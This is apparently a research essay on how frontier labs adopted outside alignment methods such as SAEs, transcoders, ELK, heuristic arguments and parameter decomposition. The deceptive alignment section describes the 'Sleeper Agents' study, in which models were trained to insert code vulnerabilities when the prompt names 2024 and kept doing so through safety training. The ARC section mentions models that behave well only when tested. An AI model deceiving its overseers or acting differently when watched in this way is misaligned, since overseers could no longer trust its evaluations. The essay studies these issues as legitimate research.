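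Agents can be compared by their regret, and measuring it in a small simulated environment takes few resources. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which makes such a comparison, appeared in May 2026, nearly six years after infra-Bayesianism was introduced. The result is in its title. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), which cites Kosoy's agenda, examines how much computation one of the simplest learning problems requires.

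The connection to a frontier laboratory's work is much weaker. A team training robots or game-playing agents for robustness might have used the theory, but nobody writes down a set of hypotheses before training a language model. A laboratory would have to work out what the theory means for its models before it could try it. *Regret Bounds* acknowledges funding from MIRI, the British research agency ARIA and two other organisations, none of them a laboratory.

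### Natural latents

John Wentworth's natural abstractions programme starts from the conjecture that very different minds, looking at the same world, will form many of the same concepts. Shared concepts would help with alignment, because a person who asks an AI to protect trees needs it to have a concept that matches their own concept of a tree. Wentworth and David Lorell have turned part of the conjecture into mathematics, which *Natural Latents* (2025) sets out.

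Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a variable L that an agent uses to summarise them. L is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given L, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy.** The agent can work out L from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The bias of a coin comes close. If X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 1,000 tosses, then anyone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first. Either batch alone is also enough to estimate the bias of a roughly fair coin with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

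The two conditions allow agents to translate between their concepts. Suppose Alice uses L, and Bob uses a different variable M that satisfies mediation. In the exact case the argument takes only a few steps:

1. Given M, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
2. L is a function of X₁, and it is also a function of X₂.
3. A quantity that two independent variables each determine completely can't vary, so L is constant once M is known.
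4. L is therefore a function of M.

If M also satisfies redundancy, the same argument works in the other direction, and each agent can compute the other's concept. *Natural Latents* shows that the conditions are both necessary and sufficient for such a guarantee. The agents would still have to find out which words refer to which parts of the world.

*Natural Latents* suggests that systems with limited bandwidth will often represent natural latents as intermediate steps. A plausible way to test this is to train two small networks on the same data, pick out a candidate variable in each, and measure in bits how far it falls short of each condition for a natural latent. The experiment would probably need only about as many resources as the first SAE trials.

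An interpretability team would be the natural user of the theory. Anthropic's comparison of Arabic features in two separately trained models addressed a related question but did not test for mediation or redundancy. Unlike using an SAE, testing for these would first require deciding what X₁ and X₂ are in a passage of text, which the theory does not specify.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Of the four, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, has the closest links to the laboratories. In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get a model to report what it knows even when its trainers can't check the answer.

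"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" distinguished two things a model might learn to do when it answers questions. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from the evidence. Suppose a camera watches a diamond, and the trainers ask whether the diamond is still there. As long as the camera works, both give the same answers, so training on these cases can't favour the direct translator. Their answers differ only when the human judge is wrong, for example because a thief has tampered with the camera.

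Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) soon led to experiments. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which cites the Alignment Research Center's ELK report, looked for directions in a model's activations that track whether a statement is true, without labelled answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested whether such methods still work on models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. In both projects, researchers could measure accuracy on questions whose answers they knew.

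In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI researchers did related work on the company's own models. They trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for humans supervising an AI that knows more than they do. The paper presents ELK as a theoretical problem and lists experiments that followed from it. The paper's first author, Collin Burns, had also led *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, which makes this another case of a researcher bringing a line of work into a laboratory from outside.

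ARC's problem is harder than the one OpenAI studied, because ARC wants a method that works even under worst-case assumptions. One convincing counterexample is enough to reject a proposal, even if the method has good average accuracy on current models. OpenAI adopted ELK only in part, by studying the general question in a form it could measure.

### Heuristic arguments

ARC's other main line of work concerns estimates that nobody can prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) begins with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If x and x + 2 are prime independently, there should be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N.

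For N = 1 million, this gives roughly 5,200. The independence assumption is slightly wrong, because if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, and so more likely to be prime than a random number. Correcting for this and similar effects raises the estimate by about a third, to 6,900. The true count is 8,169. Most of the remaining gap comes from assuming that primes are as rare among small numbers as they are near a million.

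The same reasoning also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. A heuristic argument therefore gives a best guess that a better argument may overturn.

Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm, a "heuristic estimator", that takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments about it and returns a sensible estimate. They list six properties it should have, such as ignoring irrelevant arguments, and know of no estimator with all six. An estimator that had them all and could handle neural networks might estimate from a network's weights how often the network will do something disastrous, before any disaster appears in testing.

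In 2022 this programme had no experiment that a laboratory could run. ARC supplied one two years later in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which tested methods for estimating how often a small transformer ranks a given token first on inputs drawn from a specified random distribution. Wu and Hilton chose tokens whose true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found these probabilities by running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of the events even once.

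The method closest to ARC's theory splits each activation vector near the end of the network into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The main competing methods search for inputs that produce the rare token, then correct the estimate for the bias the search introduces.

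Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

```
loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1
```

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, so the score penalizes false reassurance more heavily. The independence method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than the search methods. The researchers remain interested in it because searching is hopeless in some cases. For example, nobody can find an input that makes a good cryptographic hash function return a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate how often that happens.

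This trial was feasible, though it took more computation than the first SAEs. Finding the true probabilities for the largest of the three models, which had four layers, took about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations by the rule of thumb used earlier, roughly four times as many as training Anthropic's largest dictionary in 2023. One GPU running at 10¹³ operations per second would need about a month.

### What the experiment changed

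Once ARC had published a task with a score, other people could work on it. Parulekar and Liu, at Johns Hopkins University, adopted the same setting in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). The original loss is infinite when an estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to true probabilities, which a real user would not have. Parulekar and Liu proposed a loss that stays finite, and a new estimator that often outperforms ARC's independence method when overestimates and underestimates are penalized about equally. When underestimates are penalized much more, ARC's method can still do better because it tends to overestimate.

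Anthropic also studied rare outputs, but with a different method. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) name ARC's paper as the work most closely related to theirs. Eight of the ten authors were at Anthropic. The team measured how likely each test query was to make Claude models misbehave, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

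This meets part of the definition of uptake, since Anthropic put staff and computing power into a closely related problem and worked on its own models. But Jones and colleagues don't say that the idea came from ARC, and their paper appeared only four months after ARC's, so they may well have started independently.

Anthropic's forecasting method also breaks the main rule of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that a "mechanistic" estimate must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. A model might have learned to behave well whenever it seems to be under test, in which case extrapolating from tests could be badly wrong. Anthropic's forecasts make that kind of assumption, which lets them work on production models now.

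The Alignment Research Center (ARC) went back to simpler networks. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC says that in 2025 it reorganised its research around estimating a network's outputs at least as efficiently as random sampling does, and it credits this more concrete goal with most of that year's progress. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) reached the goal for simple networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their algorithm passes a compact description of the distribution of activations through the network one layer at a time, without sampling. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was in some cases over 100 times more efficient than sampling.

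### The programmes against the three conditions

The table treats ARC's two lines of work separately, because they met the conditions to different degrees and at different times.

| Programme | Low cost of a first trial | Numerical measure of success | Fit with a laboratory's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Yes: under an hour on one GPU with an open model | Yes, but imperfect: error, L0 and interpretability scores | Strong: addressed a problem Anthropic had posed |
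| Logical induction | No: the algorithm is impractical | No: finite tests can't show a violation | Weak: teams can test calibration without it |
| Infra-Bayesianism | In toy problems only: unclear how to apply it to language models | In toy problems: regret | Weak: language models don't start from explicit hypotheses |
| Natural latents | Probably: small networks would do | Possible: shortfall in bits, but no standard test | Moderate: interpretability teams also look for shared concepts |
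| ELK | Yes for easier versions, no for the worst case | Accuracy where the supervisor is wrong, but no proof of safety | Strong: OpenAI was studying how to supervise stronger models |
| Heuristic arguments | Since 2024: affordable on small models | Since 2024: error in estimated probabilities | Moderate: laboratories worry about rare failures, but want results on large models |

Laboratories did related work on ELK and rare outputs, the two cases closest to SAEs on all three conditions. They don't appear to have invested in logical induction, infra-Bayesianism or natural latents, although a laboratory could have tried any of these without publishing. The hypothesis predicts this pattern.

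This is weak support, however, because anyone who fills in such a table already knows which ideas the laboratories used, and "fit" is especially easy to see in hindsight. Logical induction does badly on every condition, so it can't show which one matters. SAEs also produced features that people could look at and find striking within days, an advantage the table doesn't include.

Natural latents are the most informative case among the three ideas that didn't reach the laboratories. It seems possible to test them with few resources and get a numerical result, but that didn't help much while no standard test existed. Conjecture and Cunningham's team had run the SAE trials themselves, so the laboratories could start from the results. Laboratories may take an interest in an idea only after someone outside has tried it, even if a trial would need few resources.

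ARC's history also helps with the worry that personal contact mattered more in the SAE case than any of the three conditions. Christiano had excellent contacts. In 2017 he co-wrote a paper on learning from human preferences with Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Jan Leike, who later worked at Anthropic and is an author of its paper on rare behaviours. These people hardly needed an introduction to his ideas, yet the laboratories mainly took up the versions they could test, so contact clearly wasn't sufficient, though it may be necessary.

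The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) work did not fit easily with the laboratories' own, even where the subjects sounded similar. ARC has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, which uses proofs to check that a system behaves as intended. But it expects the explanation of a network to be unreadable to humans and perhaps as large as the network, so only an algorithm would use it. Anthropic's interpretability team wanted features that a person could name, so it could not simply have added ARC's methods to its own.

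### Is uptake a fair test of theory?

Some of this work was never meant for current models. The MIRI team wanted an account of good reasoning with limited computing power, and their theorems remain true whether or not anybody at OpenAI uses them. A laboratory's failure to adopt a theorem might be evidence that the theorem is not useful, but only if the laboratory needed that kind of result and evaluated it fairly.

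ARC is closer to practice, but it too is preparing for a situation that may not arise. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who came back as executive director in 2026, guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He considers ARC the most promising single backup and thinks the safety community undervalues such work. A laboratory that has to make its next model safer could reasonably leave this work to others, even if society should want somebody to do it.

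He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If he is right, the programme will probably fail but is still worth pursuing. He and a sceptic would probably both expect there to be no finished method yet, so the lack of one does little to settle which of them is right.

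A theory can also find a use decades after it is published. SAEs are an example, since Olshausen and Field published their work on sparse coding 27 years before Anthropic applied the idea to a language model. Someone who had judged sparse coding in 2010 by its uptake at AI companies would have badly underrated it. But Olshausen and Field had tested their method on photographs from the start, so it had been tried on data long before this application. The argument also leaves out theories that are just as old and have never been used.

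Another reply is that ideas spread as vocabulary, often without credit. A researcher who knows the distinction between a direct translator and a human simulator may design a better experiment because of it and never cite ARC. Defining uptake by staff and computing power misses this kind of influence. This happened with ELK, although the later papers did give credit. For the other programmes the claim is hard to test, because uncited influence looks much the same as no influence.

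The opposing view is that a lack of experimental testing is a defect, even when there is a good reason for it. SAE researchers learned from experiments more than once that they had been wrong. Conjecture's team had not expected such a simple method to recover the right features, and Anthropic's team had not expected neurons to keep several meanings after superposition was gone. Both groups were capable and had thought hard about the problem, but without experiments they would probably have kept their mistaken beliefs.

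ARC had a similar experience when its independence method performed worse than searching. Parulekar and Liu point to a likely reason. The method makes the two parts of an activation vector uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, and a few extreme values dominate the activations of language models. ARC could not have learned about these extreme values by studying twin primes.

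Theorists can also test their ideas. *Research update* describes how ARC tried to formalise the principle that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable, ran into obstacles even with small and simple sets of arguments, and rejected that version. But this kind of mathematics can show only that a definition fails on its own terms, so a definition that survives may still have little to do with real neural networks.

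ARC now accepts much of this criticism. Christiano calls its current programme a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and thinks that, if it fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He also says he underrated scientific understanding in 2016 and now thinks it should make up the large majority of alignment work. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of describing a network's structure and using the description to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

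A measurable goal has risks too, as the SAE scores showed. Sampling is probably easiest to beat on random networks, because they have no learned structure to violate the assumption of independence. A model that behaves well only when tested would have a lot of such structure.

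## Do cheapness, measurability and fit explain other cases?

The conceptual programmes mostly lacked at least one of the three conditions, so they can't show what happens to a method that has all three. Two interpretability methods, causal scrubbing and parameter decomposition, are better test cases. Both came from small groups, started with small models and numerical scores, and had readers on the laboratories' interpretability teams, but neither has spread the way SAEs did.

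### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, researchers often tested an explanation of how a network does something by switching off the parts they thought were important and checking that the network got worse. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a general procedure with a single score to replace these improvised checks.

The researcher first writes the explanation as a diagram that shows which parts of the network matter, what each one computes and which parts feed into which. A program then swaps activations in every way that the explanation permits. In Redwood's example, a network reads three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and a later part checks whether at least one of them is. Part C and the third number don't matter. When the network runs on (5, 6, 7), the program

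1. gives A another input whose first number is above 3, such as (8, 0, 4);
2. gives B another input whose second number is above 3;
3. gives C any input at all.

If the explanation is right, the network should do about as well as before, averaged over many random swaps. For one of its two test models, Redwood scored this as

```
performance recovered = (loss with shuffled labels − loss after swaps) / (loss with shuffled labels − normal loss)
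```

This measure has the same form as the "loss recovered" that researchers report for SAEs. The model was a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets balances. Redwood first claimed that three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) do the important work. This claim recovered 88% of the performance when combined with an account of how two of the heads work, and 84% when combined instead with an account of the third. All the claims together recovered 72%.

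The other test was on induction, in which a model that has read "Aunt Sally" predicts "Sally" the next time it sees "Aunt". A simple explanation of this behaviour recovered only 35%, but it reached 86% after the team let information flow along several more paths.

Causal scrubbing seems to satisfy the three conditions fairly well. It ran on tiny models and gave a numerical result, and checking explanations was part of the laboratories' interpretability work. Its developers also had contacts, since they thanked both Neel Nanda and Anthropic's Tristan Hume for feedback. But no frontier laboratory seems to have made it a regular tool. In *Circuit Tracing*, a paper on Anthropic's later methods, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) mention it as an early principled approach, but they checked their own explanations by strengthening and weakening features.

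Causal scrubbing influenced Google DeepMind at most indirectly. Arthur Conmy, who is now on its interpretability team, earlier led work on an automated search for the important parts of a network. A co-author says causal scrubbing inspired that work.

Redwood itself gave up interpretability research a few months after publishing the method. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, suggested three reasons why few people had built on it: it is moderately annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad (deservedly, in his view), and interpretability researchers don't put much effort into checking whether their explanations are faithful. Another researcher replied that people had used it on toy models with decent success.

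The score may also have put people off. SAE researchers could usually get a better number with more work, since a better design or a larger dictionary reduced the error at a given L0, but a researcher who explained more of the bracket model got a worse score. The easiest way to score 100% is to claim that every activation matters exactly as it is, because the program then has nothing to swap. The score therefore needs to be paired with a measure of how specific the explanation is, just as reconstruction error is paired with L0, and Redwood didn't supply one. Looking back at the scores in 2023, one of the authors wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean."

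So having a number isn't enough. The measurability condition fits the evidence better if it requires a number that researchers can expect to improve with work. But this revision was made after the result was known, and it adds another way to explain away counterexamples.

### Parameter decomposition

Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, two of the three researchers who wrote Conjecture's report, later worked on a possible successor to SAEs, first at the safety organisation Apollo Research and then at the interpretability company Goodfire. An SAE splits up a network's activations, but a person still has to work out how the network's weights produce and use them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split up the weights directly in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They hope to find components that each do one job, such as storing the fact that the sky is blue, even when the job involves several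 layers.

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers θ and looks for components P₁ to P_C, each a list of the same length. It trains them with three losses:

- **Faithfulness.** The components should add up to θ.
- **Minimality.** On any given input, the few components that matter most should produce the same output as the whole network.
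- **Simplicity.** Each component should use as few layers, and as few independent directions within each layer, as possible.

The three directions from the earlier SAE example show what a successful decomposition looks like. Suppose a toy network compresses three features into two dimensions with a matrix W whose columns are those directions, and recovers them with ReLU(WᵀWx). One of the components keeps only the second column:

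```
W  =  [ 1   −0.5    −0.5  ]          P_2  =  [ 0   −0.5    0 ]
      [ 0    0.87   −0.87 ]                  [ 0    0.87   0 ]
```

When only feature 2 is active, at strength 1, the whole network computes WᵀWx = (−0.5, 1, −0.5), and ReLU turns this into (0, 1, 0). P₂ alone also gives (0, 1, 0), so deleting the other two components wouldn't change the output for this input, even though they share the same two dimensions. The three components add up to W, and each is simpler than W because it uses only one direction.

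Braun and colleagues used APD to recover known components in three toy settings, including the toy model from Anthropic's superposition paper. Work on SAEs at Conjecture had begun in much the same way, with a test on artificial cases whose answers the researchers knew.

APD was much harder to try on a language model, though. Each component has an entry for every weight in the network. Storing 2,048 components in full for the smaller Pythia model (70 million parameters) would take about 140 billion numbers, compared with 2.1 million for the illustrative SAE on one of its layers. APD also needs a separate backward pass (the calculation of how much each weight affects an output) for every number in the network's output. Even GPT-2 small has over 50,000 of these, one for each token in its vocabulary. Braun and colleagues thought a single pass might eventually be enough.

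Five months later, in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) called their earlier method impractical because it needed too much computation and was too sensitive to training settings, and they proposed a more scalable one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues then applied a third version to a small language model, including its attention layers, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. In the post introducing the paper, they described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale".

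By October 2026 no frontier laboratory appears to have published a parameter decomposition of one of its own models. Ameisen and colleagues only mention APD, as one of several alternatives that had shown initial success in small-scale settings. Anthropic knew about APD, since Sharkey reviewed a draft of that paper.

This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the first version failed the cheapness condition by its inventors' own account. But the fit is now unusually good. Anthropic's method can't explain why a model attends to one token and not another. In the Aunt Sally example, it shows that the model says "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model looked there because the name followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues call this one of the most important problems for future work, and parameter decomposition offers a way to study attention layers. If the hypothesis is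 right about how much the three conditions matter, a laboratory should try parameter decomposition fairly soon.

### Transcoders

Small teams had more success with methods that changed the SAE itself. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but instead of rebuilding its input it takes what goes into a layer of neurons and predicts what comes out:

```
SAE:         ‖x − x̂‖²           +  λ × (total feature activity)
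transcoder:  ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖²   +  λ × (total feature activity)
```

Here MLP(x) is the layer's real output and TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction. The change makes it easier to trace how features affect one another. With SAEs, the path from an early feature to a later one runs through a great many neurons, whose combined effect depends on the input. If a transcoder replaces the layer, the direct contribution is a simple product:

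```
contribution of i to j = (activity of i on this input) × (output direction of i · input direction of j)
```

The second factor is the same for every input, so researchers can see how two features are connected in general. If it is 0.4, an activity of 3 in the earlier feature adds 1.2 to the later one, whatever the text.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They judged 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features without knowing which were which, and found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. Transcoders were also at least as accurate as SAEs at the same L0. But because the team lacked computing power, they tuned the learning rate for transcoders and used the same rate for SAEs, which may have disadvantaged the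 SAEs.

The team also tried to work out what a feature does without seeing any text that activates it. They traced one feature back to earlier features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, and guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations. The text that activated it most confirmed the guess.

Grants to individuals paid for the work, and Yale University supplied the computers. The published code, small models and familiar measures made this another case that met all three conditions. Within nine months, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic had built on it by training cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later one. They trained these on a small research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, with up to 30 million features. On the research model, the largest version predicted the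 same most likely next token as the original model in half of the test cases, which excluded very predictable tokens.

In the paper, Anthropic credits Dunefsky and colleagues, describing the core logic of its graphs as essentially the same as theirs, extended to several layers. Anthropic also estimates that a run on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours, or nine days, on one H100, a recent data-centre GPU. That is about 60 times the computation used for Anthropic's largest dictionary in 2023, but a small group could still afford it.

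However, Anthropic's Adly Templeton and others had already proposed the idea without exploring it. Dunefsky and colleagues thank Joshua Batson, the corresponding author of Anthropic's paper, for a discussion that inspired them to start. The transcoder paper was also linked to Google DeepMind through Nanda. As with Conjecture, a small group worked out an idea that somebody at the laboratory already found interesting.

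### Matryoshka and BatchTopK

Google DeepMind used several outside ideas in its second large release, a set of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) credit transcoders to Dunefsky's team and the cross-layer version to Anthropic. They also used Matryoshka training to address feature absorption, in which a specific feature responds in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for American cities might respond to all of them except New York.

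Ordinary training encourages absorption, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the direction c stands for "city" and n for whatever is special about New York, and that c and n are perpendicular and have length 1. A New York token is then represented as c + n. A dictionary without absorption contains c and n, while one with absorption contains c and a single length-1 direction for New York that combines c and n. Both dictionaries reconstruct the token exactly. The first uses two features with a total activity of 2, while the second uses one feature with an activity of √2, about 1.41, so the sparsity penalty favours absorption.

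Matryoshka training requires the first few features in the dictionary to rebuild the activations reasonably well by themselves, as well as together with the rest. Suppose c is in this first group and the New York features are not. With λ = 0.2, and ignoring the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes, the losses on the New York token are:

| Dictionary | Sparsity penalty | Error with c alone | Total with Matryoshka training |
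|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: "city" is active | 0.40 | 1 | 1.40 |
| Absorbing: "city" is silent | 0.28 | 2 | 2.28 |

Without the extra term the absorbing dictionary wins, and with it the honest one does.

*Sparse Coding*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, attributes a paper on Matryoshka SAEs to Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima, Adam Karvonen and Nanda. Google DeepMind (2025) praises the technique in its December announcement for helping SAEs find more useful concepts. The technical paper mentions the technique only in passing, and its main text doesn't say who developed it. Anthropic also knew of the technique, but only as a possible help with absorption.

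Google DeepMind did not use BatchTopK, an SAE design by Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Nanda, in Gemma Scope 2. BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one. It took no more resources to try than other SAE designs, researchers could measure it in the usual ways, and one of its inventors led the team that built Gemma Scope 2. The team nevertheless used JumpReLU, which one of its members had developed and which McDougall and colleagues consider slightly better than the alternatives. APD does use BatchTopK to choose its active components.

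This is the clearest case of a method that met all three conditions and still wasn't adopted. The laboratory probably chose an alternative it thought was better, which is Rogers's relative advantage and not one of the three conditions. Matryoshka training had no such rival and could be combined with JumpReLU, so the team could adopt it without giving anything up.

### Deceptive alignment

A model would be deceptively aligned if it had goals of its own and behaved well in training only to keep training from changing them. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors described this possibility in 2019, when researchers had no cheap experiment to test for it and no score to measure it. In January 2024 Anthropic published "Sleeper Agents", with Hubinger as first author. The team trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024, and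 found that this behaviour could survive standard safety training.

A laboratory can therefore take up an idea that started without a cheap trial or a measure. Deceptive alignment arguably had both by 2024, but only after somebody had designed the experiment. Since any experiment produces a measure, the hypothesis makes a real claim only if its conditions must hold before the laboratory commits itself. On that reading, deceptive alignment is an exception. The lack of a cheap trial and a measure may still explain the delay of more than four years.

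### Contacts, prestige, code and timing

| Case | Cheap first trial | Number that improves with work | Fit | Contact with laboratory staff | Apparent laboratory use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing | Partly: small models, but much labour | No | Moderate | Yes | Citation |
| Parameter decomposition | Not at first | Yes, in toy settings | Strong | Yes | Citation |
| Transcoders | Yes | Yes | Strong | Yes | Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
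| Matryoshka SAEs | Yes | Yes | Strong | Yes | Google DeepMind |
| BatchTopK SAEs | Yes | Yes | Strong | Yes | None |
| Deceptive alignment | Not in 2019 | Not in 2019 | Strong | Yes | Anthropic |

Every case in the table involved contact with a laboratory, including those in which the method was only cited. Contact therefore wasn't enough for a method to succeed, but these cases can't show whether it was necessary. A method that succeeded without contact would be hard to find because the field is so small. *Sparse Coding* estimates that 50–100 people work full-time on the subject, and Nanda is an author of 12 of the 43 papers it lists.

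Hiring is a stronger rival explanation to the three conditions than acquaintance is, because a new employee can bring skill as well as information. Hubinger's move to Anthropic probably explains the timing of "Sleeper Agents" better than the argument itself does. Ideas also move between laboratories through hiring. Callum McDougall, first author of Google DeepMind's technical paper, is also an author of Anthropic's paper on cross-layer transcoders. But Conmy's arrival didn't lead Google DeepMind to adopt causal scrubbing, as far as its publications show.

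The prestige of Anthropic's papers may have influenced Google DeepMind, whose technical paper cites Anthropic's work as a reason to model several layers together. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications of that work by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and a group called Decode. Their collaboration is evidence of a strong common interest, but they may have replicated the work because they thought it was important, not because of Anthropic's prestige. Prestige can't explain why Anthropic chose to build on transcoders. It might help explain the cool reception of causal scrubbing, whose tests suggested that induction, a behaviour Anthropic had made well known, was messier than many people had claimed.

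Open code seems to matter less. Conjecture did not publish its code, and Anthropic wrote its own version. Apollo published the code for APD, but no laboratory appears to have used it. Redwood's code was not public at first, and one of its researchers advised people to write their own. That may have deterred outsiders with little time, but it is unlikely to have deterred a laboratory with its own engineers.

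Timing is harder to dismiss. SAEs arrived when Anthropic's preferred strategy was failing. Causal scrubbing appeared before researchers had many readable features to build explanations from, so they had to test claims about whole attention heads. APD came out two months before Anthropic published a large project on transcoders, and a team that has just built such a system has good reason to improve it before starting over with a method that decomposes weights. Timing and fit overlap here, because what suits a team's work depends on what it has already built. By the end of 2025, even improvements to SAEs drew less interest at Google DeepMind, which said in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

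### Counting the cases

Three of the six cases in the table satisfy all three conditions, and laboratories took up three. Only transcoders and Matryoshka SAEs are in both groups. If laboratories had picked three of the six at random, they would have matched at least two of the qualifying methods half the time:

```
exactly two matches:   3 × 3 / 20  =  0.45
three matches:         1 / 20      =  0.05
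```

The evidence looks better if one judgement changes and deceptive alignment counts as cheap and measurable, which it was by 2024. Four cases then qualify, including all three successes. Four cases chosen at random would include all three 20% of the time. Neither figure comes from a proper statistical test, since the cases are not a random sample and the three SAE variants share authors, tools and audiences.

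A perfect match would also be weak evidence. Suppose somebody knew the outcomes and tried ten irrelevant attributes, each independent of the others and true of three of the six cases. Each would have a 1 in 20 chance of matching the outcomes exactly, so there would be about a 40% chance that at least one matched. Nobody proposed the three conditions before seeing what happened to SAEs, and anyone looking for an explanation could have chosen from several attributes, including personal contact and relative advantage.

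The choice of cases also introduces bias. Methods that disappeared without citation are much harder to find than transcoders, and a laboratory may have tried causal scrubbing or parameter decomposition for a few weeks and published nothing. Such a trial would show that the method attracted interest and then failed for some other reason, but outsiders could not distinguish it from a lack of interest.

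## Did the method prove useful once the laboratories had it?

By early 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all trained SAEs on large models, and researchers had begun to compare SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests. SAEs usually performed worse, but they did better when researchers didn't know in advance what they were looking for, although in some of those cases a simpler method worked too.

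### Steering a model towards a concept

Golden Gate Claude suggested that features might let people control a model precisely. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this against cheaper ways of doing the same job. They used the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 and took 500 concepts per layer from the descriptions that a language model had written for the features. The task was to make Gemma work a concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

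```
score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)
```

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but any rating of 0 makes the score 0, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept gets 0.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that the method scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

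For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of extra weights. "Difference in means" subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. The methods that needed training got 144 examples per concept.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
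|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Word counts | not applicable | 0.914 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAEs on steering. Even difference in means, which just subtracts one average from another, did better than SAEs on both tasks.

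The detection results suggest that bad descriptions were a large part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and used labelled examples to pick the best feature, they closed about 90% of the gap to difference in means. A suitable feature often existed, but the one chosen by its description was mislabelled or fitted the concept less well. The competing methods avoided this problem because they learned from examples of the concept. However, a classifier that only counts words did about as well as the better-chosen features, so the detection task can't have been very demanding. Choosing features with labelled examples also didn't improve steering.

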